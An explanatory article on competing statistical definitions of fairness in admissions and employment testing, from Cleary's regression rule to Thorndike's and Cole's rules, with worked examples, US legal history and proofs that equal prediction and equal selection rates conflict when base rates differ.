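# Fairness definitions for selection tests: can equal predictive validity coexist with equal selection rates?

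## What can be equal when a test selects from two groups?

A selection test helps a university or employer choose among applicants when it has too few places for all of them. The best-known American example is the SAT, the College Board's college admissions test. More than 2 million students in the high school class of 2025 took it, according to the College Board's *SAT Participation in the Class of 2025 Surpasses 2 Million Test Takers* (2025). Most four-year colleges in the United States no longer require the SAT or ACT, but they consider scores that applicants submit, as the Texas Education Agency notes. Groups of applicants often differ in their average scores and in how well they do later. Since the 1960s, psychometricians, who specialize in mental measurement, have proposed formal definitions of fair selection from such groups, many of which are incompatible with one another.

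All the fairness definitions start from the same setup. Applicants from two groups take a test meant to predict a later outcome, called the *criterion*, such as first-year grades, a degree or job performance. Places are limited, so the institution selects the applicants who score at or above a *cutoff*. It also needs a pass point on the criterion, such as graduating or keeping the job, that separates success from failure.

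### Four rates from one set of counts

Suppose a university has 120 places and 600 applicants, 400 from group A and 200 from group B. Its test sorts them into high, middle and low scorers. In past years, 80% of high scorers, 50% of middle scorers and 20% of low scorers in each group earned a degree. The test therefore has *equal prediction*, meaning that a given score predicts the same chance of success (or the same average result) in both groups. Group A has 100 high scorers, 200 middle scorers and 100 low scorers. Group B has 20, 40 and 140. If the university selects the high scorers, it fills all 120 places.

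| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, selected | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Group A, rejected | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Group B, selected | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Group B, rejected | 48 | 132 | 180 |

Each group has four cells, and simple division gives four rates.

| Rate | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of applicants who would succeed if selected | 200/400 = 50% | 64/200 = 32% |
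| Selection rate | share of applicants whom the university selects | 100/400 = 25% | 20/200 = 10% |
| Success rate among the selected | share of those selected who succeed | 80/100 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Selection rate among the capable | share of those who would succeed whom the university selects | 80/200 = 40% | 16/64 = 25% |

The university applied one cutoff to everybody. A dean who worries about dropouts will find the two groups identical, because four in five of the selected students in each group graduate. But applicants who would have graduated had a 25% chance of a place if they were in group B, compared with 40% if they were in group A.

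The success rates in the table match exactly only because everyone above the cutoff has the same score. On a finer scale, the group with more very high scorers would usually have a somewhat higher success rate among those selected, even if each score meant the same chance of success in both groups. A real university also couldn't fill in the "would succeed" column for the applicants it rejects. It can calculate the selection rate and the success rate among those selected, but it has to estimate the base rate and the selection rate among the capable.

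### The regression line and the validity coefficient

Real tests have many more than three scores, and psychometricians usually describe prediction with a line. Plot each past student as a dot, with the test score on the horizontal axis and the criterion, say the first-year grade average, on the vertical. The *regression line* is the straight line that runs closest to the dots, in the sense that it makes the sum of the squared vertical distances as small as possible:

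predicted criterion = intercept + slope × score

The slope is the gain in predicted grades for each extra point on the test. The intercept sets the height of the line. The dots lie above and below the line, and this scatter is the part of the students' grades that their test scores do not predict.

The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between score and criterion within a group. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means all the dots lie on a rising line. If the coefficient is 0.5, an applicant who scores one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the group's average has a predicted criterion result half a standard deviation above the group's average. The spread of actual results around that prediction is still large, about 87% of the spread in the whole group's results.

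Because the coefficient compares people with others in their own group, it does not measure how high the prediction line lies. Two groups can therefore have the same coefficient and different lines. Cole gives an example in *Bias in Selection*, a report for the organisation behind the ACT. There are 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 places, and both scales are in standard deviations. The coefficient is 0.5 in each group, and both lines have a slope of 0.5, but the minority line lies half a point higher. Minority applicants average one point less on the test and afterwards do as well as the majority. At a score of 0, the predicted result is 0 for a majority applicant and 0.5 for a minority applicant. An institution that used the majority line for everyone would therefore predict results for minority applicants that were, on average, half a point too low every year. This is called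 *underprediction*, and predicting results that are too high for a group is called *overprediction*.

Two groups can also have the same line but different coefficients. The slope equals the coefficient multiplied by the spread of the criterion and divided by the spread of the scores, so a group whose scores are bunched together can have a lower coefficient on the same line. If the spread of scores in one of Cole's groups were halved, with its line and the scatter around it unchanged, the coefficient would drop from 0.5 to about 0.28. "Equal predictive validity" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean equal coefficients, so that the test ranks people about equally well inside each group, or equal prediction, which requires that the lines coincide. The second meaning is the relevant one for an institution that compares applicants across groups.

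### Gaps in averages and bias

In everyday argument, people often call a test biased because one group scores lower on it. Flaugher (1977), in *The Many Definitions of Test Bias*, listed this among the common misinterpretations of test scores. In 2019, a letter asking the Regents of the University of California to drop admissions tests cited racial gaps in scores as a sign of bias. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) answered that groups differ in schooling and family income, and that faulting a test for reflecting this is like "blaming a thermometer for global warming". That comparison assumes the test is accurate, which was the point in dispute. Under the more careful professional standards that the council quotes, a gap should prompt closer scrutiny for bias but does not establish it.

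A gap in average scores cannot show that the test in particular is biased, because grades differ between the groups too. *Eliminating standardized tests in college admissions* (Zwick, 1999) reports data from 45 colleges for 1985. African American students averaged 466 on the mathematics part of the SAT and white students 564. Their high school grades averaged 3.18 and 3.40, and their college grades 2.14 and 2.66. Anyone who treats the gap in scores as proof of bias must also call the grades biased, though two separate sets of teachers gave them. Some critics would accept that conclusion, so the argument does not end the dispute.

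Cole also invented a case with the same test scores as her example with parallel lines, so the minority again averages one standard deviation lower. In this second case, the two groups share a single regression line, and the minority does correspondingly worse on the criterion, with a base rate of 31% against the majority's 50%. In both cases, a common cutoff of 0.71 fills the 100 places and selects 4.5% of minority and 23.9% of majority applicants. The test underpredicts minority applicants' performance on the criterion in the first case but predicts it as accurately as the majority's in the second. Because the scores and selection rates are the same in both cases, detecting this difference requires data on how applicants later perform on the criterion.

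Equal average scores don't guarantee equal prediction either. Cole describes two groups with the same average score and the same spread, but with a flatter prediction line for the minority. One cutoff would select the same share of each group, but a high score would predict lower performance for a minority applicant than for a majority applicant. Zwick's figures include a mild real example. The average verbal and mathematics SAT scores add up to 1,079 for Asian American students and 1,077 for white students. Asian American students earned average college grades of 2.80, compared with 2.66 for white students, and an equation that predicted everyone's grades from SAT scores alone underestimated the Asian American average by 0.08 of a grade point.

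Psychometricians therefore look for bias in what a score implies about the person who earned it. This narrows the question considerably. Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, points out that a prediction model can be the same for every group while the test still has serious negative consequences for some of them. The approach also depends heavily on the criterion. If professors unfairly give one group lower marks, a test that predicts those marks accurately will pass the check while reproducing the unfairness.

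### How the question arose, 1964 to 1976

Geisinger, in *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing*, dates the real beginning of this research to the early 1960s. A dispute over a job at an electronics factory helped bring the issue into federal law. Leon Myart, a Black man with training in radio and television repair, applied for semi-skilled work at a Motorola plant in the Chicago area. The company turned him down, saying he had failed a written test. Kovarsky (1966), in *The Harlequinesque Motorola Decision and Its Implications*, reports that a hearing examiner for the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission ruled on 26 February 1964 that Motorola had discriminated. The examiner thought Myart had passed, which would have been enough to decide the case, but also called the test inherently discriminatory. The commission later declined to endorse that part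 of the ruling.

By then it had alarmed the US Senate, which was debating the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Several senators feared that Title VII, the part of the bill on employment, would outlaw every test on which white applicants did better. Senator Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect professionally developed tests, but it failed because it would have protected bad tests along with good ones. Two days later he offered a substitute, which passed. It allows an employer to act on the results of a professionally developed ability test, provided that the test "is not designed, intended or used to discriminate".

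In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what the word "used" meant. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, it began to require two aptitude tests for new hires in its better departments. The Court noted another case in which 58% of white and 6% of Black test takers had passed a battery that included the same two tests, and it traced such gaps to the inferior education that Black people had received in segregated schools. It held that an employer whose test shut out Black applicants had to show that the test was related to job performance, so the legal question became largely one of prediction. The Court did not hold that a gap alone made a test unlawful, but it also did not accept the company's lack of discriminatory intent as a defence.

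A similar dispute arose over college admissions. In 1963 Clark and Plotkin, who had followed Black students at integrated colleges, suggested that the SAT might not be a valid predictor of these students' success. Cleary checked this in *Test Bias* (1966), a study of three colleges done at the Educational Testing Service, which develops the SAT. Few colleges recorded their students' race, so at two of the three, pairs of judges sorted students by their identification photographs. Cleary counted a test as biased for or against a group if it made consistent errors in predicting that group's results. At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the common line overpredicted Black students' grades. Three colleges are far too few to show whether the SAT is biased in general, but the study gave the field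 its first formal definition of test bias.

In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) count more than a dozen fairness criteria proposed between 1966 and 1976, and find that several are identical to definitions that computer scientists proposed about forty years later. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject in March 1976, but soon afterwards the work nearly stopped, with no agreement on which definition to use. In Cole's example with a single regression line, the institution would select between 4.5% and 20% of minority applicants, depending on the definition it adopts. The psychologist Robert Thorndike had warned in 1971 that a definition based on individuals' predicted results and one based on the results of whole groups "will always be in conflict".

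Because the university's test has equal prediction, it seems fair to treat applicants with the same score alike. It also seems fair to select both groups at the same rate. With 120 places for 600 applicants, that rate is 20%, which means 80 students from group A and 40 from group B. But group B has only 20 high scorers. To reach 40, the university would have to admit 20 middle scorers from group B, each with a 50% chance of a degree, and turn away 20 high scorers from group A, each with an 80% chance. As long as the two groups' scores differ in this way, the university may be unable to meet both demands.

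## Which definitions of fair selection have been proposed?

By 1973 psychologists had at least seven definitions of fair selection to choose from, including treating equal scores alike and selecting both groups at the same rate. Each definition requires a particular quantity to be the same in every group. In the formulas below, P(A | B) is the probability of A among the people for whom B is true.

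### Rules about individual predictions

Cleary's definition of test bias amounts to a rule of equal prediction:

average criterion result at a given score = the same in every group, at every score

Consistent errors in either direction break the rule, but in the 1968 journal version of the study, Cleary thought "unfair" applied particularly when the predictions were too low.

The rule also tells an institution what to do when the groups' regression lines differ. It predicts each applicant's result from the line of the applicant's own group, ranks everybody by predicted result and fills its places from the top. If *a* is a line's intercept, *b* its slope and *c* the group's cutoff, the two cutoffs must satisfy

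*a*₁ + *b*₁*c*₁ = *a*₂ + *b*₂*c*₂

Su (1976) points out in *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection* that no other use of the same scores gives a higher average criterion result among the people selected, so the institution has a strong reason to favor this rule. Its main weakness is that it can exclude a group for which the test predicts poorly, even if many members of that group would succeed.

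Cleary's rule also ignores how widely actual results scatter around the predictions. Suppose two applicants both have a predicted result 0.3 above the pass point. In the first applicant's group, results scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.6, and in the second's with a standard deviation of 0.9. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the first applicant has a 69% chance of passing and the second a 63% chance. The psychologist Robert Guion had argued in 1966 that an employer discriminates unfairly if people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of being hired. Einhorn and Bass turned this into a rule for setting cutoffs in 1971:

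P(success | score exactly at the cutoff) = the same in every group

An employer who accepts a 30% risk of failure sets each group's cutoff where the predicted result is about half a standard deviation of the scatter above the pass point, which is 0.3 above it in the first group and 0.45 in the second. When both groups have the same scatter, the cutoffs are the same as under Cleary's rule. Su shows that the Einhorn and Bass rule produces the fewest selection errors if rejecting someone who would have succeeded counts the same as selecting someone who fails.

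Cole called this the "employer's model", because the employer decides how much risk to take and the applicants bear the consequences. Applicants from the less predictable group need higher predicted performance than others to be selected, for a reason unrelated to them as individuals. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Guion also saw a practical difficulty, which is that nobody can observe a probability of success. An employer sees whether the people it hired succeeded, and needs a statistical model to estimate anyone else's chances.

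### Rules about groups

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a procedure could be fair to each member of a lower-scoring group and still unfair to the group as a whole. His argument rests on the fact that tests predict imperfectly. If two groups share one regression line with a slope of 0.5, and their average scores are one standard deviation apart, their average criterion results will be only half a standard deviation apart. The groups overlap more in what they later achieve than in their scores. A common cutoff will therefore give the lower-scoring group a smaller share of the places than its share of the people who would succeed. Thorndike's remedy was the constant ratio rule:

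selection rate ÷ base rate = the same in every group

If 40% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the second group should have twice the selection rate of the first.

The constant ratio rule fixes how many people an institution selects from each group but not which people, so the institution could satisfy it by choosing at random within each group. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration's training of air traffic controllers, notes that the rule does not depend on the correlation between test and criterion. If the people selected from one group are much less likely to succeed, more of them will drop out during training, and the disparity will reappear there.

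Cole presented her own proposal as a refinement of Thorndike's. The equal opportunity rule counts only the applicants who would succeed:

P(selected | would succeed) = the same in every group

Cole argued that two applicants who could both do the work should not have different chances of being selected because of the groups they belong to. She thought this claim was especially hard for public colleges and government agencies to reject, because they can't easily put their own interest in successful students or staff above applicants' rights.

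An institution can't tell in advance which applicants are capable, so the guarantee applies to groups on average. Two applicants with the same score and the same prospects may get different decisions. The rule also treats a bare pass and a brilliant performance alike. Cole accepted this, and thought it reasonable where an institution gives everyone who performs adequately the same reward, such as a degree or continued employment.

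Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, considered the reverse condition:

P(success | selected) = the same in every group

Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Linn did not recommend this rule. Its appeal is that selected people from every group succeed at the same rate. But at a common cutoff, the group with more very high scorers usually has the higher success rate. To equalize the rates, the institution has to set a higher cutoff for the lower-scoring group.

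These three rules are connected by simple arithmetic:

selection rate among the capable = success rate among the selected × (selection rate ÷ base rate)

For group B in the university example, 0.80 × (0.10 ÷ 0.32) gives the 25% in the table. Linn's rule requires the first factor to be the same across groups, Thorndike's the ratio in brackets, and Cole's the product of the two.

### Quotas, equal rates and a stated preference

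A quota fixes each group's share of the places in advance. If an institution has 50 places, and reserves half of them for a group with 100 applicants, it sets the cutoff so that 25% of that group gets in. The quota can follow any standard, such as the group's share of the population. If it follows the group's share of the applicants, it produces equal selection rates:

P(selected) = the same in every group

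This rule needs no data on the criterion, so it is easy to check. It appeals to people who doubt that the groups differ in ability, or who think that any difference comes from past injustice. But because the rule ignores the criterion, an institution can meet it while selecting people who have little chance of success. US federal guidelines issued in 1978 contain a looser version. Under these guidelines, Lewis reports, a hiring procedure has an "adverse impact" if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer must then show that the procedure is fair.

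The psychologist Richard Darlington, who had used correlations to show that several of these rules conflict, suggested in 1971 that institutions should state their preferences openly. An institution first decides how much lower a minority applicant's criterion result could be while leaving that applicant as desirable as a majority applicant. It calls this amount *k*. It then selects the applicants with the highest predictions of

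criterion − *k* × *C*

where *C* is 0 for a minority applicant and 1 for a majority applicant. Setting *k* to zero brings back selection by predicted result, as under Cleary's rule. Darlington wanted people to stop talking about "cultural fairness" and talk about "cultural optimality" instead, which would separate a policy question, the size of *k*, from the empirical question of how well the test predicts.

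Data cannot determine what *k* should be. Cole also objected that both quotas and Darlington's proposal can lead an institution to neglect the criterion. Selection may do people more harm than good if it requires money and effort from them and large numbers of them then fail.

### One pool of applicants under every rule

Cole compared the rules on several invented pools of applicants. Her Case B is the earlier example with a single regression line. In it, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Test scores and criterion results follow bell curves, the validity coefficient is 0.5 in each group, and the predicted criterion result is half the test score. The majority averages 0 on both scales, and the minority averages −1 on the test and −0.5 on the criterion. With the pass point on the criterion at 0, the base rates are 31% for the minority and 50% for the majority.

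Cole calculated the cutoffs and selection rates for every rule in the table except equal success rates. The figures for that rule, and the two columns on the right, follow from the same bell curves. Each cell gives the minority figure first.

| What must be equal | Cutoffs | Selection rates | Success rates among the selected | Selection rates among the capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate among the selected | 0.88 / 0.70 | 3.0% / 24.3% | 76% / 76% | 7% / 37% |
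| Prediction, or chance of success at the cutoff | 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.5% / 23.9% | 74% / 76% | 10% / 37% |
| Selection rate ÷ base rate | 0.11 / 0.78 | 13.3% / 21.6% | 63% / 77% | 27% / 34% |
| Selection rate among the capable | −0.02 / 0.81 | 16.4% / 20.9% | 61% / 78% | 32% / 32% |
| Selection rate | −0.16 / 0.84 | 20% / 20% | 59% / 78% | 38% / 31% |

Under Cleary's rule, the two groups have the same cutoff because they have the same regression line. In either group, someone who scores 0.71 has a predicted result of about 0.36 and a 66% chance of success. The scatter around the line is also the same, so the Einhorn and Bass rule gives the same cutoff. But a score of 0.71 is 1.71 standard deviations above the minority's average and only 0.71 above the majority's, so a smaller share of the minority scores that high.

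At this common cutoff, 76% of the selected majority applicants and 74% of the selected minority applicants would succeed. To remove this small difference, the institution has to raise the minority cutoff to 0.88, which eliminates about a third of the few minority applicants who would otherwise get in. In this pool, requiring equal success rates gives the minority fewer places than any of the rules Cole worked through.

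The constant ratio rule has the opposite effect. The minority's base rate is 0.62 times the majority's, but at the common cutoff its selection rate is only about 0.19 times the majority's. The institution therefore lowers the minority cutoff and raises the majority cutoff until the ratio of selection rates is also 0.62. Then 37% of selected minority applicants would fail, compared with 23% of selected majority applicants. Because of this difference, applicants who would succeed still have a lower chance of selection if they are in the minority, 27% against 34%. The equal opportunity rule closes this gap by lowering the minority cutoff further, to just below zero.

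Under equal selection rates, each group's cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations above its own average. A capable minority applicant then has a 38% chance of selection, compared with 31% for a capable majority applicant. Someone who accepts Cole's equal opportunity rule should therefore think that equal selection rates favor minority applicants too much in this pool. Anyone who accepts Cleary's rule will object even to Cole's, because under Cole's the institution selects a minority applicant at the minority cutoff who has about a 50% chance of success and rejects a majority applicant just below the majority cutoff who has a 68% chance.

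Darlington's *k* can measure how far apart the rules are. Because the slope is 0.5, the cutoffs differ by twice *k*. With *k* at 0.5, the cutoffs are one point apart, and the institution selects 20% of each group. The equal opportunity rule gives the same cutoffs as a *k* of about 0.42, the constant ratio rule as one of about 0.34, and Cleary's rule as one of 0. Linn's rule gives a *k* of about −0.09, which amounts to a preference for the majority.

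Su argues that every rule contains hidden judgments about the value of each outcome, and that these judgments change with the data. In Cole's Case A, the minority regression line is parallel to the majority's but half a point higher, and the two groups have the same base rate and validity coefficient. Here Cleary's rule, the Einhorn and Bass rule, the constant ratio rule and the equal opportunity rule imply no preference for either group. They all select 20% of each group, with cutoffs of −0.16 for minority applicants and 0.84 for majority applicants, and 31% of the capable applicants in each group get in. An institution that adopted the equal opportunity rule would therefore favour minority applicants, relative to their predicted results, in the other pool but not in Case A.

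The constant ratio and equal opportunity rules also do not always help a minority. If the data in Case B are reversed so that the majority scores lower, a common cutoff of 0.10 fills the places and selects about 46% of the minority and 14% of the majority. Both rules would then lower the cutoff for the majority. Su cites Petersen and Novick's example of Chinese American or Japanese American applicants, who might find it harder to get in under these rules if they outscored white applicants.

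### When a test predicts poorly for one group

The groups in Case B have the same validity coefficient, but in Cole's Case D it is 0.4 for the minority and 0.6 for the majority. The minority also averages one standard deviation below the pass point on the criterion, so 15.9% of its members could succeed, compared with 50% of the majority. Under Cleary's rule, the institution fills all 100 places with the top quarter of the majority. The last person it selects has a predicted result about 0.4 above the pass point.

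A minority applicant's predicted result would have to be 1.4 above the group's average result to be the same. Each standard deviation on the test adds only 0.4 to the prediction, so the applicant would have to score 3.5 standard deviations above the group's average score. Practically nobody in a group of 100 does, so the institution selects no minority applicants, although about 16 of them could succeed.

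The low base rate accounts for much of this. If the minority's coefficient were also 0.6, a score 2.3 standard deviations above average would be enough, but only about one applicant in 100 would reach it. Case C shows the effect of poor prediction alone. The two groups have the same average scores, average criterion results and base rate (50%), but the coefficient is 0.2 for the minority and 0.7 for the majority. Under Cleary's rule, the institution selects about a quarter of the majority and about one minority applicant in 100. Half of the minority could succeed, but the test barely distinguishes them from the other half, so predictions for all minority applicants are close to the group's average and very few are high enough for selection.

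Poor prediction has the opposite effect when places are plentiful. If the institution in Case C had room for 80% of its applicants, the cutoff would be below the average prediction, and almost all minority applicants would get in because hardly any would have predictions below the cutoff. Cleary's rule therefore penalises a poorly predicted group mainly when selection is strict, as at competitive universities.

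Under the equal opportunity rule, the institution would have to select more people from a poorly predicted group to reach the same share of its capable members. It would select about 27% of the minority and 18% of the majority in Case C, and 17% of the minority in Case D. Cole regarded this as a merit because it puts the burden of poor prediction on the institution, which can find a better test, rather than on the applicants, who can't. But in Case D, only about a third of the selected minority applicants would succeed, compared with 84% of the selected majority applicants.

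### Where to put the pass point

Most of these rules depend on what counts as success, and Thorndike's constant ratio rule is especially sensitive to that choice. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that, under the usual assumptions about scores and performance, an institution can make any disparity in selection rates satisfy the rule by choosing a suitable cutoff for acceptable performance.

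In Case B, with the pass point at 0, the minority's base rate is 0.62 times the majority's. If the institution counts any result above −1 as acceptable, the base rates are 69% for the minority and 84% for the majority, and the ratio rises to 0.82. If it requires results above 1.5, the base rates are 2.3% and 6.7%, and the ratio falls to 0.34. At a pass point of about 2.8, which roughly one majority applicant in 400 and one minority applicant in 2,000 would reach, the ratio is about 0.19. That matches the ratio of the selection rates under a common cutoff, which are 4.5% and 23.9%. An institution could therefore keep its common cutoff and claim to satisfy Thorndike's rule by setting the pass point so high that almost no applicant would reach it.

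The same paper proposes a way to stop anyone from choosing the pass point to suit the result they want. If an institution can accept 20% of all its applicants, acceptable performance should be the level that 20% of them could reach. In Case B, that puts the pass point at about 0.76, which 10.4% of the minority and 22.4% of the majority would reach, and the institution would select the same percentages. However, the standard for acceptable work then depends on the number of places. A college with room for everybody would have to call every applicant's performance acceptable, including that of people who would fail their courses.

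Cleary's rule avoids the problem because it compares average results and needs no pass point.

### Judging a test and judging its use

Some of the disagreement arises because the rules apply to different things. Equal prediction is a property of a test, a criterion and a population of applicants taken together, and anyone with the data can check it before a cutoff is set. The constant ratio rule, the equal opportunity rule and the rule on equal success rates apply to a decision, so the same test may satisfy them at one cutoff and violate them at another. In Case B, a common cutoff of 0.71 selects 10% of the capable minority applicants and 37% of the capable majority applicants. A common cutoff of −1 would select 74% and 94%, respectively.

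Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that Cleary's job may help explain her approach. A company that develops tests doesn't know exactly who will take them or how many places each college will have. It can try to make a test that predicts equally well for everyone, but can't guarantee that colleges will use the scores fairly. Thorndike instead took the test as given and asked how an institution should use the results.

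An institution can therefore use a biased test fairly or an unbiased test unfairly, as Flaugher (1973) observed in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*. In Case A, an institution that knows about the underprediction can select fairly under most of the rules by using separate regression lines. In Case B, the test passes Cleary's check, but a common cutoff violates both Thorndike's rule and Cole's.

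Computer scientists later gave several of these rules new names, as Hutchinson and Mitchell document.

| What must be equal | Name in the 1970s | Modern name |
|---|---|---|
| Average criterion result at each score | regression model | calibration, sufficiency |
| Chance of success at the cutoff | employer's model | no exact equivalent |
| Selection rate ÷ base rate | constant ratio model | no common name |
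| Selection rate among the capable | equal opportunity model, conditional probability model | equality of opportunity |
| Success rate among the selected | equal probability model | predictive parity |
| Selection rate | quota model, with quotas in proportion to applicants | demographic parity, independence |

The match in the first row is only approximate, because Cleary's rule is about average results, while sufficiency requires the whole distribution of results at each score to be the same in every group. The modern term *separation*, or "equalized odds", refers to a stricter version of the equal opportunity rule that also requires the same chance of selection in every group for applicants who would fail.

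The older literature attributes some definitions inconsistently. Lewis credits the equal opportunity rule to Darlington, and Cole herself noted that it satisfies one of the definitions Darlington had considered and rejected. Lewis also credits the rule on equal success rates to Einhorn and Bass, although their rule concerns only applicants at the cutoff. In Case B, the Einhorn and Bass rule selects 4.5% of the minority, while equal success rates would allow only 3%.

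## Can equal prediction and equal selection rates hold together?

People use "equal predictive validity" for three properties, and the answer depends on which one they mean. Equal validity coefficients can coexist with equal selection rates, and so can equal success rates among the selected, though the latter involves a trade-off. If the groups' base rates differ, equal prediction at every score is incompatible with equal selection rates at every common cutoff.

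### Equal validity coefficients

Adding a fixed number of points to every score in a group does not change that group's validity coefficient. In Cole's Case B, the minority averages one point less than the majority, and the coefficient is 0.5 in each group. If an institution adds one point to every minority score, which amounts to scoring each group against its own average, both groups' scores follow the same bell curve. A common cutoff of 0.84 then selects 20% of each group, and both coefficients are still 0.5.

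However, the groups no longer share a prediction line. Before the adjustment, everyone's predicted criterion result was half their score. This is still true for the majority, but a minority applicant's predicted result is now 0.5 less than half the adjusted score, because the bonus raised the score without improving later performance. At an adjusted score of 0.84, the predicted chance of success is 69% for a majority applicant and 46% for a minority applicant.

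Comparing only the coefficients would not reveal this. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, a National Academies Press chapter on a US Department of Labor employment test, therefore treats comparing prediction equations as the more relevant check for bias.

Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* notes that a fixed bonus also equalizes selection rates only if the two groups' scores have the same spread. If the minority's standard deviation in Case B were 0.8 instead of 1, the cutoff of 0.84 would select about 15% of the minority after the bonus, compared with 20% of the majority. Converting each score to a percentile within the applicant's own group, as US employment offices once did, equalizes the rates even when the spreads differ. The conversion is slightly nonlinear, so it lowers the coefficients in both groups from 0.5 to about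 0.49.

### Equal prediction at every score

The proof that equal prediction conflicts with equal selection rates takes only a few lines. Let *f*(*s*) be the chance that an applicant with score *s* would succeed. Equal prediction means that *f* is the same function in both groups. In each group,

base rate = average of *f*(*s*) over the group's applicants

Now suppose that every common cutoff selects the same share of each group. The groups then have the same distribution of scores, because the same share of each scores above 50, above 51 and so on. Their base rates must also be equal, because both are averages of the same function over that distribution. If the base rates differ, either some scores predict different outcomes in the two groups or some cutoff selects the groups at different rates.

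In the university example, high, middle and low scorers have an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of a degree. The base rates, 50% in group A and 32% in group B, differ only because group B has a larger share of low scorers. If group B had the same mix of scores as group A and each score still meant the same chance of a degree, group B's base rate would also be 50%.

Cleary's definition concerns average criterion results rather than chances of success, but the same argument applies if *f*(*s*) is the average result at score *s*. When the prediction line is straight, the gap between the groups' average results equals the slope times the gap between their average scores. In Case B, that is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Two groups that share a rising line but differ in average results must therefore also differ in average scores.

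Darlington reached a similar result through correlations in 1971. As Hutchinson and Mitchell report, Darlington restated Cleary's rule as a condition on how strongly group membership correlates with test scores:

correlation of group with score = correlation of group with criterion ÷ correlation of score with criterion

In Case B, this is 0.196 ÷ 0.528, or about 0.37. Darlington also considered a rule requiring zero correlation between group and score. The two rules can hold together only if group membership is uncorrelated with the criterion.

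Even a perfectly accurate test would not remove this conflict, although it would remove some other conflicts between fairness definitions. Suppose the university could foresee exactly who would earn a degree. Equal prediction would hold, because everyone with a favorable forecast would succeed, whatever their group. If the university had room for all the capable applicants, it would select 50% of group A and 32% of group B, which are the base rates. With its actual 120 places, it could draw lots among the 264 capable applicants, and would then select about 23% of group A and 15% of group B. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, also observe that equal selection rates rule out a perfect predictor when base rates differ.

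An institution that insists on equal selection rates must therefore make some wrong decisions. If it selects a smaller share of a group than the base rate, it rejects some people who would have succeeded, and if it selects a larger share, it accepts some who will fail. The share of wrong decisions in a group is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. When both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 18 percentage points at the university. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) contains a general version of this result.

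Using a test that is unrelated to the outcome doesn't make the two properties compatible either. In a lottery where every applicant draws a random number, any cutoff selects the two groups at the same rate on average. But among the applicants who draw a given number, 50% of those from group A and 32% of those from group B would succeed, so the lottery has equal selection rates without equal prediction. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, are therefore wrong to make an exception for predictions unrelated to the outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, correctly state that no score of any kind has both properties when base rates differ.

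Equal base rates allow equal prediction and equal selection rates to hold together, but don't guarantee that they will. Suppose half of a group's applicants are high scorers and half are low scorers, with the same 80% and 20% chances as before. The group's base rate is 50%, like group A's. If the university selects only high scorers, it takes 50% of this group and 25% of group A.

### Equal success rates among the selected

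Many people who ask for equal predictive validity want only that selected applicants from each group succeed equally often, which is a weaker requirement. An institution can meet it while selecting from each group at the same rate, even when base rates differ. Suppose an employer selects 20 people from each of two groups of 100 applicants, whose base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 30% base rate |
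|---|---|---|
| Selected, would succeed | 15 | 15 |
| Selected, would fail | 5 | 5 |
| Rejected, would succeed | 35 | 15 |
| Rejected, would fail | 45 | 65 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Success rate among the selected | 75% | 75% |
| Selection rate among the capable | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the rejected who would have succeeded | 44% | 19% |

Meeting both conditions disadvantages capable applicants in the group with the higher base rate. They have a 30% chance of selection, compared with 50% for equally capable applicants in the other group. Garg and colleagues show that when selection rates and success rates among the selected are both equal across groups, the selection rates among capable applicants must be inversely proportional to the base rates. Here the ratio is 30 to 50, so even if the employer selected every capable person in the second group, it could select at most 60% of the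 capable people in the first. This limit falls as the base rates move further apart.

The employer would also need a test that is more valid in one group than in the other. Suppose scores and criterion results follow bell curves, and the employer takes the top 20% of scorers in each group. For 75% of those selected to succeed, the validity coefficient has to be about 0.45 in the group with the 50% base rate and about 0.74 in the other, where fewer applicants are capable and the test has to identify them more precisely. In this setting, the two groups can't have equal validity coefficients if their success rates and selection rates are both equal. If the coefficient were 0.74 in both groups, about 92% of those selected from the first group would succeed. The employer could bring this down to 75% only by deliberately passing over some of that group's strongest applicants.

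The combination breaks down once people ask for equal success among the rejected as well, meaning that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have succeeded. Each group's base rate is a weighted average:

base rate = selection rate × success rate among the selected + rejection rate × success rate among the rejected

For the two groups in the table, this gives 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.50 and 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.1875 = 0.30. If both success rates and the selection rate were the same in the two groups, the base rates would be the same too. This is the earlier proof applied to a test with only two scores, "select" and "reject". Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Petersen and Novick considered this pair of conditions in 1976, with success rates equal across groups among both the selected and the rejected, but did not recommend it because they thought it required unusual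 circumstances.

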